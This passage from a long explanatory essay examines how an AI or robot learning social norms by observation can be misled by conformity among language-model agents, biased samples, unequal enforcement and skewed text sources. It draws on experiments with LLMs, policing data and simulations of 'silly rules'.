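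YS then had one agent voice concerns and ask whether it was the only one. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios. For the eighth, GPT-4o, it rose that much in 48% of scenarios, and in 64% when the agent hinted that several others agreed with it. But when the agent announced that 80% had opposed the policy in an anonymous poll, GPT-4o's figure was 25%. People have sometimes changed much faster after learning what others really thought. A robot that learned about norms in simulations like these might therefore expect an unpopular rule to last longer than it would among people.

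### When learners copy each other

An observer can also overestimate how much evidence a majority provides. Suppose the home has no rule about the doors, and a newly arrived robot sees two people leave, both by the right door. This happens by chance a quarter of the time. The robot starts with odds of 0.5 to 1 that the left door is forbidden and raises them to 0.5 × 1.9², or 1.8 to 1. If it obeys any candidate norm with odds above 1, it will use only the right door from then on.

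A second robot sees the same two exits and one by the first robot, so it calculates odds of 3.4 to 1 and uses the right door too. If each later robot also sees one exit by each of its predecessors, the tenth sees 11 exits by the right door and calculates odds of about 580 to 1. But only the first two exits contain information about the home, so the odds should still be 1.8 to 1. The error would grow faster if the robots also reprimanded people at the left door, since each reprimand would raise the next robot's odds almost tenfold.

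A robot could avoid this by ignoring other robots, but it can't ignore everyone who learned by watching, because that includes most of the people in the home. The mistaken norm may also become real. If the residents start to follow the robots and expect each other to do the same, they will have a norm against using the left door, even though nobody ever had a reason for one.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed how language models can settle on an arbitrary convention in this way. In most of the experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five meetings, and their instructions didn't mention a wider group. Groups running on three of the four models all agreed on a letter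 by the 15th round. The exception was Llama 2, the oldest and least capable model.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when their agents had shown no preference at first. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting and about 56% by their third. The share rose because of how they responded to failed matches. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next in only 45%. Once M had a small lead, agents using it matched more often and kept using it.

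An observer who arrived later and saw every agent choose M might conclude that they had always preferred it, but separate tests at the start would have shown no preference. The observer also couldn't tell how firmly the group held to the convention. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the share of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Earlier experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

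De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions that agents did have leanings about. They told one agent at a time which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked it to choose. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the choices fitted one formula:

P(A) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here P(A) is the probability that the agent chooses opinion A, and m is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

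Suppose β is 2, and compare a weak leaning towards A with a strong one.

| Leaning towards A | P(A) if the group is evenly split | P(A) if 90% of the group support B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (h = 0.1) | 60% | 6% |
| Strong (h = 0.5) | 88% | 23% |

Agents with the weak leaning usually choose A in an evenly split group. But if 90% already support B, each agent that chooses again has a 94% chance of choosing B, and the majority grows to about 97%. The group's starting split can therefore determine which opinion nearly everyone ends up holding. With the strong leaning, the majority for B shrinks until most agents support A.

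De Marzo and colleagues estimated that a majority against the agents' own leaning could persist for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30% with ChatGPT. In one test, they added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured opinion to a group of 50. The group's majority switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 left. They call such a state misaligned because the group's view differs from the one it would reach from an even start, but that view isn't necessarily worse.

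### How readily language models follow a group

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested whether a single language model follows a group that is plainly wrong. They asked 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) questions from three tests, then asked again after telling each model what other models had supposedly answered. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to the others' wrong answer.

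| What the others answered | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (hard science) | SimpleQA (recall of facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Most gave the same wrong answer, one the correct answer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |

Models switched to the majority's wrong answer most often when they could not check the answer, as with dates and other numbers. Some had only guessed the right answer, so little was lost when they switched. But even when models had kept their answer after a single peer disagreed, a unanimous wrong group changed it about 15% of the time on MMLU and 34% on GPQA. Larger models didn't resist better, though more accurate ones did on the two multiple-choice tests.

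Whether a model follows the majority also depends on who is in it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models wrong answers from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even when the groups were a meaningless division into blue and green, the models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time from peers of their own colour and 4.2% from peers of the other.

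A newcomer to the home with the prayer room should pay more attention to its own group, because it has to follow that group's rules. But Soffer and colleagues' questions had one correct answer for everyone, so the peers' colour should have made no difference. Adding a peer from the other group who gave the correct answer raised the rate at which models followed their own group's wrong answer to 21.4%. If models learn norms in the same way, an outsider's justified criticism could make them more likely to follow their own group's bad rule. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels.

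The most recent test, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models had to fill the gap in ten sentences, such as one about hikers who want to see "a ___ view". The researchers asked each model 100 times to see which words it used by itself. They then offered it four words, first without other people's answers and then with the supposed answers of up to ten participants, who had all chosen a word the model was less likely to choose.

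When ten participants chose a word that the models also used by themselves, the models chose it 49 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never used but that was close in meaning to their favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The effect hardly grew between five and ten participants. Choosing the group's word did no harm here, because several words fitted each gap. But a learner of norms also often faces several plausible readings of what people do, and the models followed the group most when more than one answer was plausible.

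None of these experiments measures how often a model misidentifies a norm. Unlike the correct answer to an exam question, a norm depends partly on what others do and expect. But the experiments show that language models' answers are not independent once they can see each other's, so an observer who treats the agreement of twenty such agents as twenty separate pieces of evidence is likely to be overconfident.

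### Rewarding agents for fitting in

Some designs make fitting in with a community the goal. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, EvolutionaryAgent, and tests it with models such as GPT-3.5 in a simulated society that runs from the year 2000 to 2050. Each agent has a personality, a career and a set of values. An observer, usually another language model, scores each agent's fitness from its conduct and its answers to a questionnaire about the current norms. Offspring of the highest-scoring agents then replace the lowest-scoring ones, inheriting a mixture of their parents' traits with some random changes.

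In the full design, the norms also change from one generation to the next:

next norms = Evolve(conduct of the highest-scoring agents, direction chosen by the designer)

In most of the experiments, however, Li, Sun and their colleagues wrote each decade's norms and questions beforehand. EvolutionaryAgent's scores stayed fairly stable when the norms changed, while two other kinds of agent, which learned from feedback but did not compete to survive, did worse for a time. The test shows that selection can produce agents that keep up with norms, but not that those norms are worth following.

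In this design, an agent that objects to a bad norm gets a low score, so it is likely to disappear, and the next norms come from the conduct of agents that scored well. Reform would have to come from the designer's chosen direction or from agents that happen to satisfy the current norm while departing from it in some useful way. Li, Sun and their colleagues acknowledge that they consider only whether agents fit the norms, whatever those norms are. They add that the process could produce unethical norms and that regulators should step in if it does.

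Their results also suggest why a society needs nonconformists. They attribute the population's success to its variety, because when the norms changed, some agents probably already had strategies that suited the new ones. Larger populations and more frequent random changes also raised the average score. A designer who removed every unusual agent as soon as its score dropped would lose this advantage.

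The same worry applies to systems that learn from their users' reactions. The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* considers a scheme in which each community's feedback continually adjusts that community's version of a model, while feedback from everyone keeps the versions from drifting too far apart. The author fears that such a model would treat whatever most people believe as true and punish anyone who disagreed. Even if 90% of people think eating meat is acceptable, someone who has concluded that it isn't should be able to reason with the model from that premise without defending it each time.

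The post suggests rewarding a model for pointing out that a view is controversial or rare and for presenting the other side fairly, whichever view it discusses. A model trained this way could still learn how common each view is. The author calls these ideas rough notes and tests none of them. One reader replies that people already agree on the values that matter most, such as not wanting humanity to die out, so a model could learn those and leave people to disagree about the rest. That would protect dissent on many questions, but someone would still have to decide which values matter most, and a majority could be wrong about that too.

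Suppose two residents of the care home defy the rule against complaining. A robot rewarded for matching the majority would treat them as violators. If their complaints later led the home to change its rule, the robot would follow the new rule as readily as the old one, but by treating them as violators it would have made that change less likely.

### When following the majority is a good bet

A newcomer who ignored the majority would make far more mistakes than one who followed it. Where people need to coordinate, an action is often right because most of them do it. In Ashery and colleagues' game, an agent that joins a group using M gains 100 points at each meeting by choosing M and loses 50 by choosing anything else. It makes no difference that the group settled on M by accident, just as it makes no difference how people came to walk on one side of a corridor.

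A majority is also useful when its members know something the newcomer doesn't. Suppose residents each have a 60% chance of correctly judging which of two exits is safer in a fire. If they judge independently, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if everyone copies the first resident, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, however many people there are. If each resident has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they all believe the same rumour, the majority in a group of 101 who judge independently will be right only about 2% of the time.

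Whether the language models in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment were wrong to give way also depends on whether their peers answered independently. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a question with four options and considers the other three equally likely. Four peers all choose the same different option. If each peer is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, each peer's choice multiplies the odds of that option against the model's answer by 4.5. Four independent peers multiply those odds by 4.5⁴, or about 410, which outweighs the model's initial odds of 27 to 1 in favor of its own answer, so it should change its answer. But if three of the peers copied the fourth, the factor is only 4.5 and the model should keep its answer.

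Making a model more stubborn is a poor general solution. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often models accepted a correct answer from others after giving a wrong one. Among the methods that required an immediate answer, every one that made models better at resisting wrong majorities also made them less likely to follow correct ones. For example, the most effective published method, which tells the model to reflect, raised the share of correct answers it kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections it accepted by 15.3 points. Step-by-step reasoning improved both figures on MMLU, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, because the models could often work out the answer themselves. On the two harder tests, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other methods.

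A newcomer learning norms also needs to belong to the group whose conduct it follows, or at least be subject to the same rules. Following the 60 exits by members of the faith makes sense for a resident who shares it but needlessly restricts anyone else. The majority's conduct is better evidence of approval when people can object without punishment. If residents are free to complain about breakfast and don't, the robot has some reason to think they accept the arrangements.

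It also matters who bears the consequences of a mistake. A robot that joins an unnecessary queue loses only a minute of its own time. If it copies twenty nurses who rush residents through breakfast, the residents bear the consequences, and the nurses' agreement is poor evidence of what the residents would choose.

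## When the observed conduct or punishment is a biased sample

Even if a robot accounts for different groups, hidden disapproval and people who copy each other, it can still infer the wrong norms because its log is a biased sample of life in the home. The robot sees some residents more than others. Staff may punish some people's violations and excuse the same conduct in others. If the robot also learns from written records, those include only what somebody thought worth writing down. Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not correct these biases.

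### Seeing some people more than others

Suppose that 5 of the home's 30 residents spend 80% of the day in the common room, and the other 25 spend 10% of it there. On average, the robot sees 4 of the sociable residents and 2.5 of the quiet ones at a time. If the sociable residents all call the nurses by their first names and the quiet ones never do, 62% of the residents in view will use first names, compared with 17% of all residents in the home.

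Anyone who judges a community by the people they meet also sees a biased sample. Jackson (2016), in *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms*, explains that people's friends have more friends, on average, than people in general do, because someone with many friends is a friend to many people. Among 135 households in an Indian village, the households with which a family exchanged favours had over 40% more favour-exchange partners than the average household.

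This distorts what people believe about a norm only if well-connected people behave differently from others. Jackson argues that they often do, because people who spend more time in company have more reason to take up sociable habits such as drinking, and people who enjoy those habits seek out more company. In a survey of more than 72,000 students at 130 colleges, the median student reported having four drinks at the last party or social occasion. More than 70% overestimated the typical student's drinking at their own college by at least one drink, and 39% by three or more. Jackson acknowledges that some students may have understated their own drinking. But students can overestimate how keen their peers are on drinking even if nobody hides an opinion, because the peers they see at parties are disproportionately the ones who go to the most parties.

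A biased sample can also change what a group does. Jackson describes an experiment from 2009 in which groups of 36 people earned money only if they all chose the same colour within 60 seconds. Each person could see only their network neighbours' choices. In 27 runs, the experimenters gave a well-connected minority a reason to prefer one colour and everyone else a reason to prefer the other. The group agreed in 24 of them, always on the minority's colour, even when the minority had only six members. An observer who arrived at the end would correctly report unanimity but could easily be wrong about what most people had wanted.

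An observer's place in the network also affects how accurately it perceives the population. According to *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), as people mix more with their own kind, members of a minority misperceive the population more and members of the majority misperceive it less. A robot that spends its time with a small, close-knit group of residents would therefore be badly placed to judge the rest of the home.

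People also choose what to let others see. Kitts (2003), in *Egocentric Bias or Information Management?*, studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives whose members hid breaches of the group's norms from everyone except people they trusted. As a result, members generally overestimated support for the norms. A robot that nobody confides in would learn of even fewer breaches, and so overestimate both how often people follow the norms and how much they approve of them.

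A few people can write much of what others read online. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared people's guesses with data from Reddit. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment, but those accounts produced 33.3% of all content, toxic or not. Participants guessed on average that 41% of accounts had posted such a comment. They were nearly right about how much content these accounts produced, so they may have mistaken a large number of posts for a large number of people.

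How much people overestimate depends on the definition of toxic. The 3.1% figure treats a comment as toxic if a classifier scored it at 0.9 or more out of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of accounts rises to 33.1%, and people's overestimate falls from 38 percentage points to 8. A machine that learns from comments is still at risk with either threshold, because prolific accounts influence its training far more than quiet ones.

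### Punishing one group and excusing another

Suppose the home forbids all residents from going into the garden alone. The new wing's residents (group A) and the old wing's residents (group B) break the rule ten times per group, and the robot sees every violation. Staff reprimand group A once and group B nine times.

The robot applies Cranefield and colleagues' sanction calculation to each group separately. It expects staff to punish about half of all violations and, as before, assumes a 1% chance of a reprimand unrelated to any norm.

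| After a resident goes out alone | Probability if the rule binds the group | Probability if there is no rule | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reprimand the resident | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 | 0.01 | Multiplies them by 50.5 |
| Staff say nothing | 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 | 0.99 | Halves them |

The ten violations in each group therefore change the odds by:

group A: 50.5 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.1

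group B: 50.5⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 10¹⁵

The robot becomes practically certain that the rule binds B and fairly confident that it doesn't bind A. It has mistaken the staff's discrimination for the norm. If it then helps enforce what it has learned, it will stop residents of the old wing at the garden door and let the others through. A second robot that watches the first will see an even clearer pattern.

A robot that ignored the two groups would have done better. It would have seen ten reprimands for twenty violations, and that evidence would have multiplied the odds of a rule for everyone by about 10¹⁴. Separating the groups kept the robot from wrongly inferring a universal ban in the prayer room example, but it causes the mistake here. The robot can't tell the two situations apart from the reprimands alone. The rule might really apply only to the old wing, perhaps because people who fall easily live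 there.

### Speeding tickets in Florida

Unequal enforcement is hard to measure because official records mostly cover people the police have already stopped. One group may receive more tickets because its members speed more or because officers stop them more readily. *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), a commentary in *Science*, calls all-else-equal comparisons "elusive" in many areas of social science and particularly hard to find in policing.

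*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) makes such a comparison using phone data from 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. The phones recorded each driver's location and speed, whether or not the police stopped them. Racial and ethnic minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to be cited for speeding than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offences did not explain the gap, so the researchers attribute it to animus.

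The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) notes that the sample contains only about 1,400 citations and that Lyft drivers speed less than most people. The researchers also had to infer drivers' race, using a model that related registered voters' self-reported information to drivers' photographs. But they avoided the main weakness of earlier comparisons, which was having to guess how each group drove.

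A gap of about 30%, though much smaller than the ninefold gap in the garden, can still reverse a learner's conclusion. With the settings above, a learner's odds rise if staff punish more than about 15% of violations and fall if they punish fewer. Suppose two groups each break a rule 200 times, and staff punish 26 of one group's violations and 34 of the other's. The odds that the rule binds the first group fall by a factor of about 120 million, while the odds that it binds the second rise by a factor of about 87 million. They move in opposite directions only because the two rates, 13% and 17%, lie on either side of 15%. A learner that knew the true rates would conclude that the rule binds both groups. Similarly, a learner that expected police to catch half of all speeding would probably conclude that speed limits bind nobody, because police punish speeding so rarely.

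Officers also influence what goes into the record after they stop someone. In most Florida counties, the fine is $135 for driving 9 miles per hour over the limit and $205 for 10 or more, according to Goncalves's *Racial Bias in Policing*. An officer can spare a driver the higher fine by writing down 9. EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021) reports that over 30% of drivers stopped by the state's highway patrol received tickets for exactly 9 miles per hour over, while fewer than 1% of tickets were for 8 or 10. White drivers were ticketed for exactly 9 over on 34% of their tickets, and minority drivers on 25%. A learner that treated the tickets as an accurate record of conduct might wrongly conclude that Florida drivers have a norm of going exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit, and that white drivers follow it more often.

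### Norms in what people write

Written sources describe far more situations than a robot could watch, so researchers have long tried to extract norms from them. In 2020, Nahian and colleagues trained a text classifier on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one. The strip supplies ready-made examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, but they show what its writers wanted to teach children, which may differ from what the adults around those children did or enforced.

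In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes and colleagues (2020) collected a wider range of everyday situations and asked people to write rules of thumb about them, each combining a judgement, such as "it is okay", with an action. They called these norms descriptive because the study recorded people's judgements without endorsing them, but in social psychologists' terms most are closer to injunctive norms.

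About 30,000 of the situations came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One was "Asking someone at the gym to stop talking to me." People post there when they are in a dispute or feel uneasy, and they have no reason to ask about a rule that everyone around them takes for granted, such as queuing at a chemist's. A learner that judged a norm's importance by how often people discussed it would give too much weight to disputed norms and overlook many of the norms that make ordinary life run smoothly.

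The rules of thumb could also be one-sided. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which reused the data to explain individuals' judgements, found that most of the situations it examined had rules supporting only one side. It filled the gap by swapping judgement words for their opposites. It also concentrated on the 30 users who had commented most on the posts, which suited a study of individuals but would be a poor way to learn what the forum as a whole thought.

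Delphi, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, used collections of this kind to answer moral questions. Users typed in an action, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's wrong". Its training data included Social Chemistry and other large sets of judgements from crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online. Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi presented what particular workers thought as ethical verdicts. Combining the workers' answers into one also hid their disagreements. The objection is partly that a common view may not be right. It also raises a sampling problem, which matters even to someone who only wants to know what people think, because the results depend on who is asked.

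### Whose norms language models reproduce

Today's large language models learn from far more text, which may cover more communities. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how accurately four of them could estimate differences between 90 societies. In the survey used for comparison, 25,422 people rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each model estimated the average rating in each society five times.

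| | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Average correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models underestimated how much societies differ and were poor at identifying which ones were stricter about a given behaviour. They also tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than the participants did, by between 0.19 and 0.64 points on average. Earlier research in the United States had found that language models estimated everyday norms there more accurately than most human participants, so good results in one country are weak evidence of accuracy in others.

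The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, but poorly on ordinary acts such as talking. They did better on behaviours that people thought critics would object to mainly as vulgar, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about how societies differ on these. The pattern is consistent with text over-representing what people find worth discussing, though 15 behaviours are too few to settle the matter.

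When the researchers left out the society's name, every model but one gave answers closest to its own estimates for the United States, which came second in the remaining model. But when the researchers compared the same answers with the survey, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. The models had reproduced their own picture of American norms, which differed from what the American participants said.

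The models made somewhat smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. Better knowledge of more developed societies may therefore not explain the smaller errors.

The survey's sample is biased too. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues reply that the students' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, but a high correlation is expected when most of the sample were students. Their stronger evidence is that the survey's results on values such as belief in God correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of nationally representative surveys. The ranking of societies is probably roughly right, but nobody has checked it for everyday norms.

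*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined what models recommend rather than what they know. The study gave three leading models 10 personal dilemmas, set in 10 countries and written in 7 languages, and compared 840 responses with answers to the World Values Survey. Overall, the models favoured individual choice over group loyalty more than people in those countries did, by 0.76 points on the study's scale. The gap was largest in Nigeria, at 1.85 points. In Japan it was reversed, at −0.43, and the researchers think the models relied on an old stereotype of Japanese tradition.

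These figures need some caution because a language model scored the responses, and advice about one person's marriage differs from an answer to a survey. The Japanese result still suggests that telling a model which country it is in may not fix the problem. All three models changed their answers when told the country, but a model can respond to a country's name with an outdated idea of its people. Wynn and colleagues argue more generally that norms vary too much and change too quickly for knowledge from training to keep up.

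### What a correction needs to know

The robot can correct for seeing some residents more than others if it knows what share of the day each one spends in the common room. It divides each sighting by that share, so the 4 sociable residents in view count as 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, and the 2.5 quiet ones as 2.5 ÷ 0.1 = 25. This gives the true figure of 17% for first names. The robot could estimate the shares from its own log if it recognised each resident, but it would need a list of residents to know whether it had missed anyone. Weighting cannot show how someone who never leaves their room behaves. It also cannot recover the breaches that people hide, unless the robot knows how often they hide them.

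A designer who trains a machine on text can similarly count each writer once instead of every comment. In Lee and colleagues' data, this would reduce the influence of accounts that had posted severely toxic comments from 33.3% to 3.1%. It would still leave out people who read the site but never post, and the designer would need another source to learn how their views differ.

Language models estimate cultural differences at about half their proper size, but doubling the estimated differences would make them less accurate. By GPT-5's average figures, doubling would increase the squared error by about 50%, because it would also double the differences that are in the wrong direction. The best simple correction would nearly halve the estimated differences, but finding that correction requires a survey of the societies concerned.

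In a test with 16 societies, asking in the local language helped a little, raising the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. But language alone doesn't identify which of the communities that speak it is meant. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models recovered the difference between their answers, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

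Cranefield and colleagues assume one punishment rate for the whole society, but the robot in the garden could estimate a separate rate for each group. Suppose it compares a rule for everyone that staff enforce in 10% of A's cases and 90% of B's with a rule for B alone, also enforced 90% of the time. The reprimands are about four times more probable under the unequally enforced rule. That is weak evidence, and all of it comes from the single reprimand in group A. Without that reprimand, the observations would be nearly three times more probable under the rule for B alone. The answer then depends mostly on how likely the robot thought each explanation was beforehand, and watching the same staff for longer would not tell it whether they have a good reason to treat the groups differently.

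Separate estimates also require a record of the violations that nobody punished. The robot has that record for the garden because it watched the door. Police records don't include drivers whom officers let pass, so Aggarwal and colleagues needed the phone data.

Another approach is to model the punishers. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, tested whether minority drivers got fewer reduced tickets because they had been driving faster. Reduced tickets didn't show the original speeds, but about a third of officers almost never reduced a ticket. Goncalves and Mello used those officers' tickets to estimate how fast each group had been going when stopped. Minority drivers had been going about 1 mile per hour faster, too little to explain the gap. They also estimated each officer's bias and found that 42% of officers discriminated.

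A robot could copy this method by finding a nurse who reprimands everyone alike and using her reprimands as a standard. But Goncalves and Mello already knew the speed limit, the scale of fines and the groups to compare, and they had hundreds of tickets per officer. A robot might see a given nurse reprimand someone only twice a month. The method also can't rule out bias in the stops, because an officer who never reduces a ticket may still choose unfairly whom to stop. To avoid that bias, the Lyft study recommends speed cameras, which treat everyone who passes them alike, though someone still has to decide where to put them.

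Cranefield and colleagues suggest, as future work, weighting sanctions by how far the learner trusts the people involved. Someone would lose influence over the learner's beliefs by often punishing trustworthy people, and gain it by punishing untrustworthy ones. This could help against a spiteful nurse, but it could do harm where enforcement is already unequal. If the robot judges residents by how often staff have reprimanded them, those in the old wing will look untrustworthy, and the nurses who single them out will look like the most reliable guides to the rules. To avoid this, the robot would need a measure of trustworthiness that doesn't come from the reprimands.

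## What can be added to observation

A statistical correction only reweights what a robot has already seen. If its log of the common room contains no reprimands, or only reprimands that fit two rules equally well, the robot needs another kind of evidence. The community can make its norms easier to see, write them down, or answer questions about them. Even a clear norm may not be worth following, so a designer may also want the robot to check what it has learned against stated values.

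### Frequent enforcement of trivial rules

A newcomer to a well-run home may watch for weeks without learning whether the staff would react to a serious violation. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that silly rules can help. Unlike important rules, such as speed limits, silly rules don't directly benefit anyone else when people obey them. But they come up often, so they give people many chances to see whether others still punish violations.

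The main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned only what makes an arrow work would drop most of these practices. But other Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. Their treatment of him is better evidence of a norm than the fact that smoking feathers is useless, though the village may have other reasons to avoid him.

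In the model, members of a group decide whether to stay. They know the group's rules from the start, but not how many of the other members are punishers, who punish every violation. In each interaction, one member is randomly chosen as the victim and another as the bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if the outsider breaks it, but silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Punishers lose a small amount, c, in each interaction by showing that they would punish. Members can leave for good at any time and receive 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

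A member estimates the share of punishers as α ÷ (α + β), where α is the number of punishers the member has counted and β is the number of others. Both include starting counts that represent prior beliefs. The density d is the share of interactions that involve silly rules. These interactions are in addition to the important ones, so at a density of 0.9, a member has nine silly-rule interactions for every important one.

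If a member's estimate falls to 40%, being the victim in an important interaction is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. Without silly rules, the member risks this loss with every observation. With a density of 0.9, only one observation in ten carries the risk, so the member can learn ten times as much for the same expected loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if c is zero, the disadvantage of not knowing the share of punishers disappears as d approaches 1.

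They then simulated groups of 100 members with various costs and densities, running 1,000 groups for each setting.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' starting estimate | Effect of a high density of silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 60%, with high confidence | Groups shrink and collapse more often as c rises |
| Members lose confidence for no good reason | 60% | 60%, with low confidence | More groups survive if c is low |
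| Punishers have become a minority | 40% | 60%, with low confidence | Groups that are no longer worth belonging to collapse sooner if c is low |

In the second situation, about 75% of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after about 250 important interactions per member, and these groups had 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

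When a group has many silly rules, c can outweigh what punishers gain from the important ones. Members are victims half the time, so with 60% punishers an important interaction is worth 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 to each punisher on average. At a density of 0.9, a punisher loses c ten times for each important interaction. That comes to 0.005 if c is 0.0005, but to 0.2 if c is 0.02, which is twice the benefit. In the simulations, settled groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when c was 0.02.

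A care robot could benefit in a similar way. To interpret the staff's silence after someone uses the left door, it has to know how reliably they react to violations, and it can estimate this from how they enforce petty rules. If they object whenever someone forgets to tap the urn, their silence at the door is strong evidence that they don't mind people using it. But real staff may enforce petty rules and let serious violations pass. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that punishers punish every violation.

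Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating all enforced rules alike. Silly rules can differ between places for no reason, which important rules rarely do, so a robot that moves to another home should expect the rule about the urn to change before the rule about reading residents' letters. If the robot can't follow every rule at once, perhaps during a fire, it should give up the silly ones first, but it can't tell which rules are silly from how severely people punish violations.

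### Practice in enforcing rules

An extra rule can also give a group practice in enforcement, according to Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, describes the experiment in detail. In each simulated world, 12 reinforcement learners took turns foraging, eight at a time, for berries of 24 colours. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry was worth only 1 point to it. The delay made it hard for the agent to work out which berry had caused the loss.

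Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. The experimenters compared populations with no taboo, populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and populations with both that taboo and one on a harmless berry. An agent that ate a forbidden berry then looked a different colour to the others, but not to itself. Whoever then hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15.

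Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with a taboo on the poisonous berry did learn, and those with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, did better. Agents with two taboos broke them more often at first because twice as many berries were forbidden, but they later ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. They were also less likely to relapse into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. Köster and colleagues think the second taboo helps because violations of both taboos look the same and call for the same response, so practice with the harmless berry helps agents enforce the rule about the poisonous one.

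People also seem to generalize what they learn about enforcement. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* tested whether people who see others punish some violations learn general rules for punishing new ones, and concluded that they do.

The second taboo was less helpful to the group's total score. Firing the beam took 20 points from the punisher, and a correct punishment moved 35 points from the offender to the punisher, so the group lost 20 points each time. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, populations with two taboos had a clearly higher total only in the third and fourth. This advantage tended to be larger when more agents were present or the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently.

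The environment marked every offender and rewarded other agents for punishing it, so these agents never had to identify a norm. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning to enforce and obey a rule that somebody else has already defined. A care robot usually has to work out what the rule is as well, and adding an arbitrary rule gives it one more to work out.

### The burden of arbitrary rules

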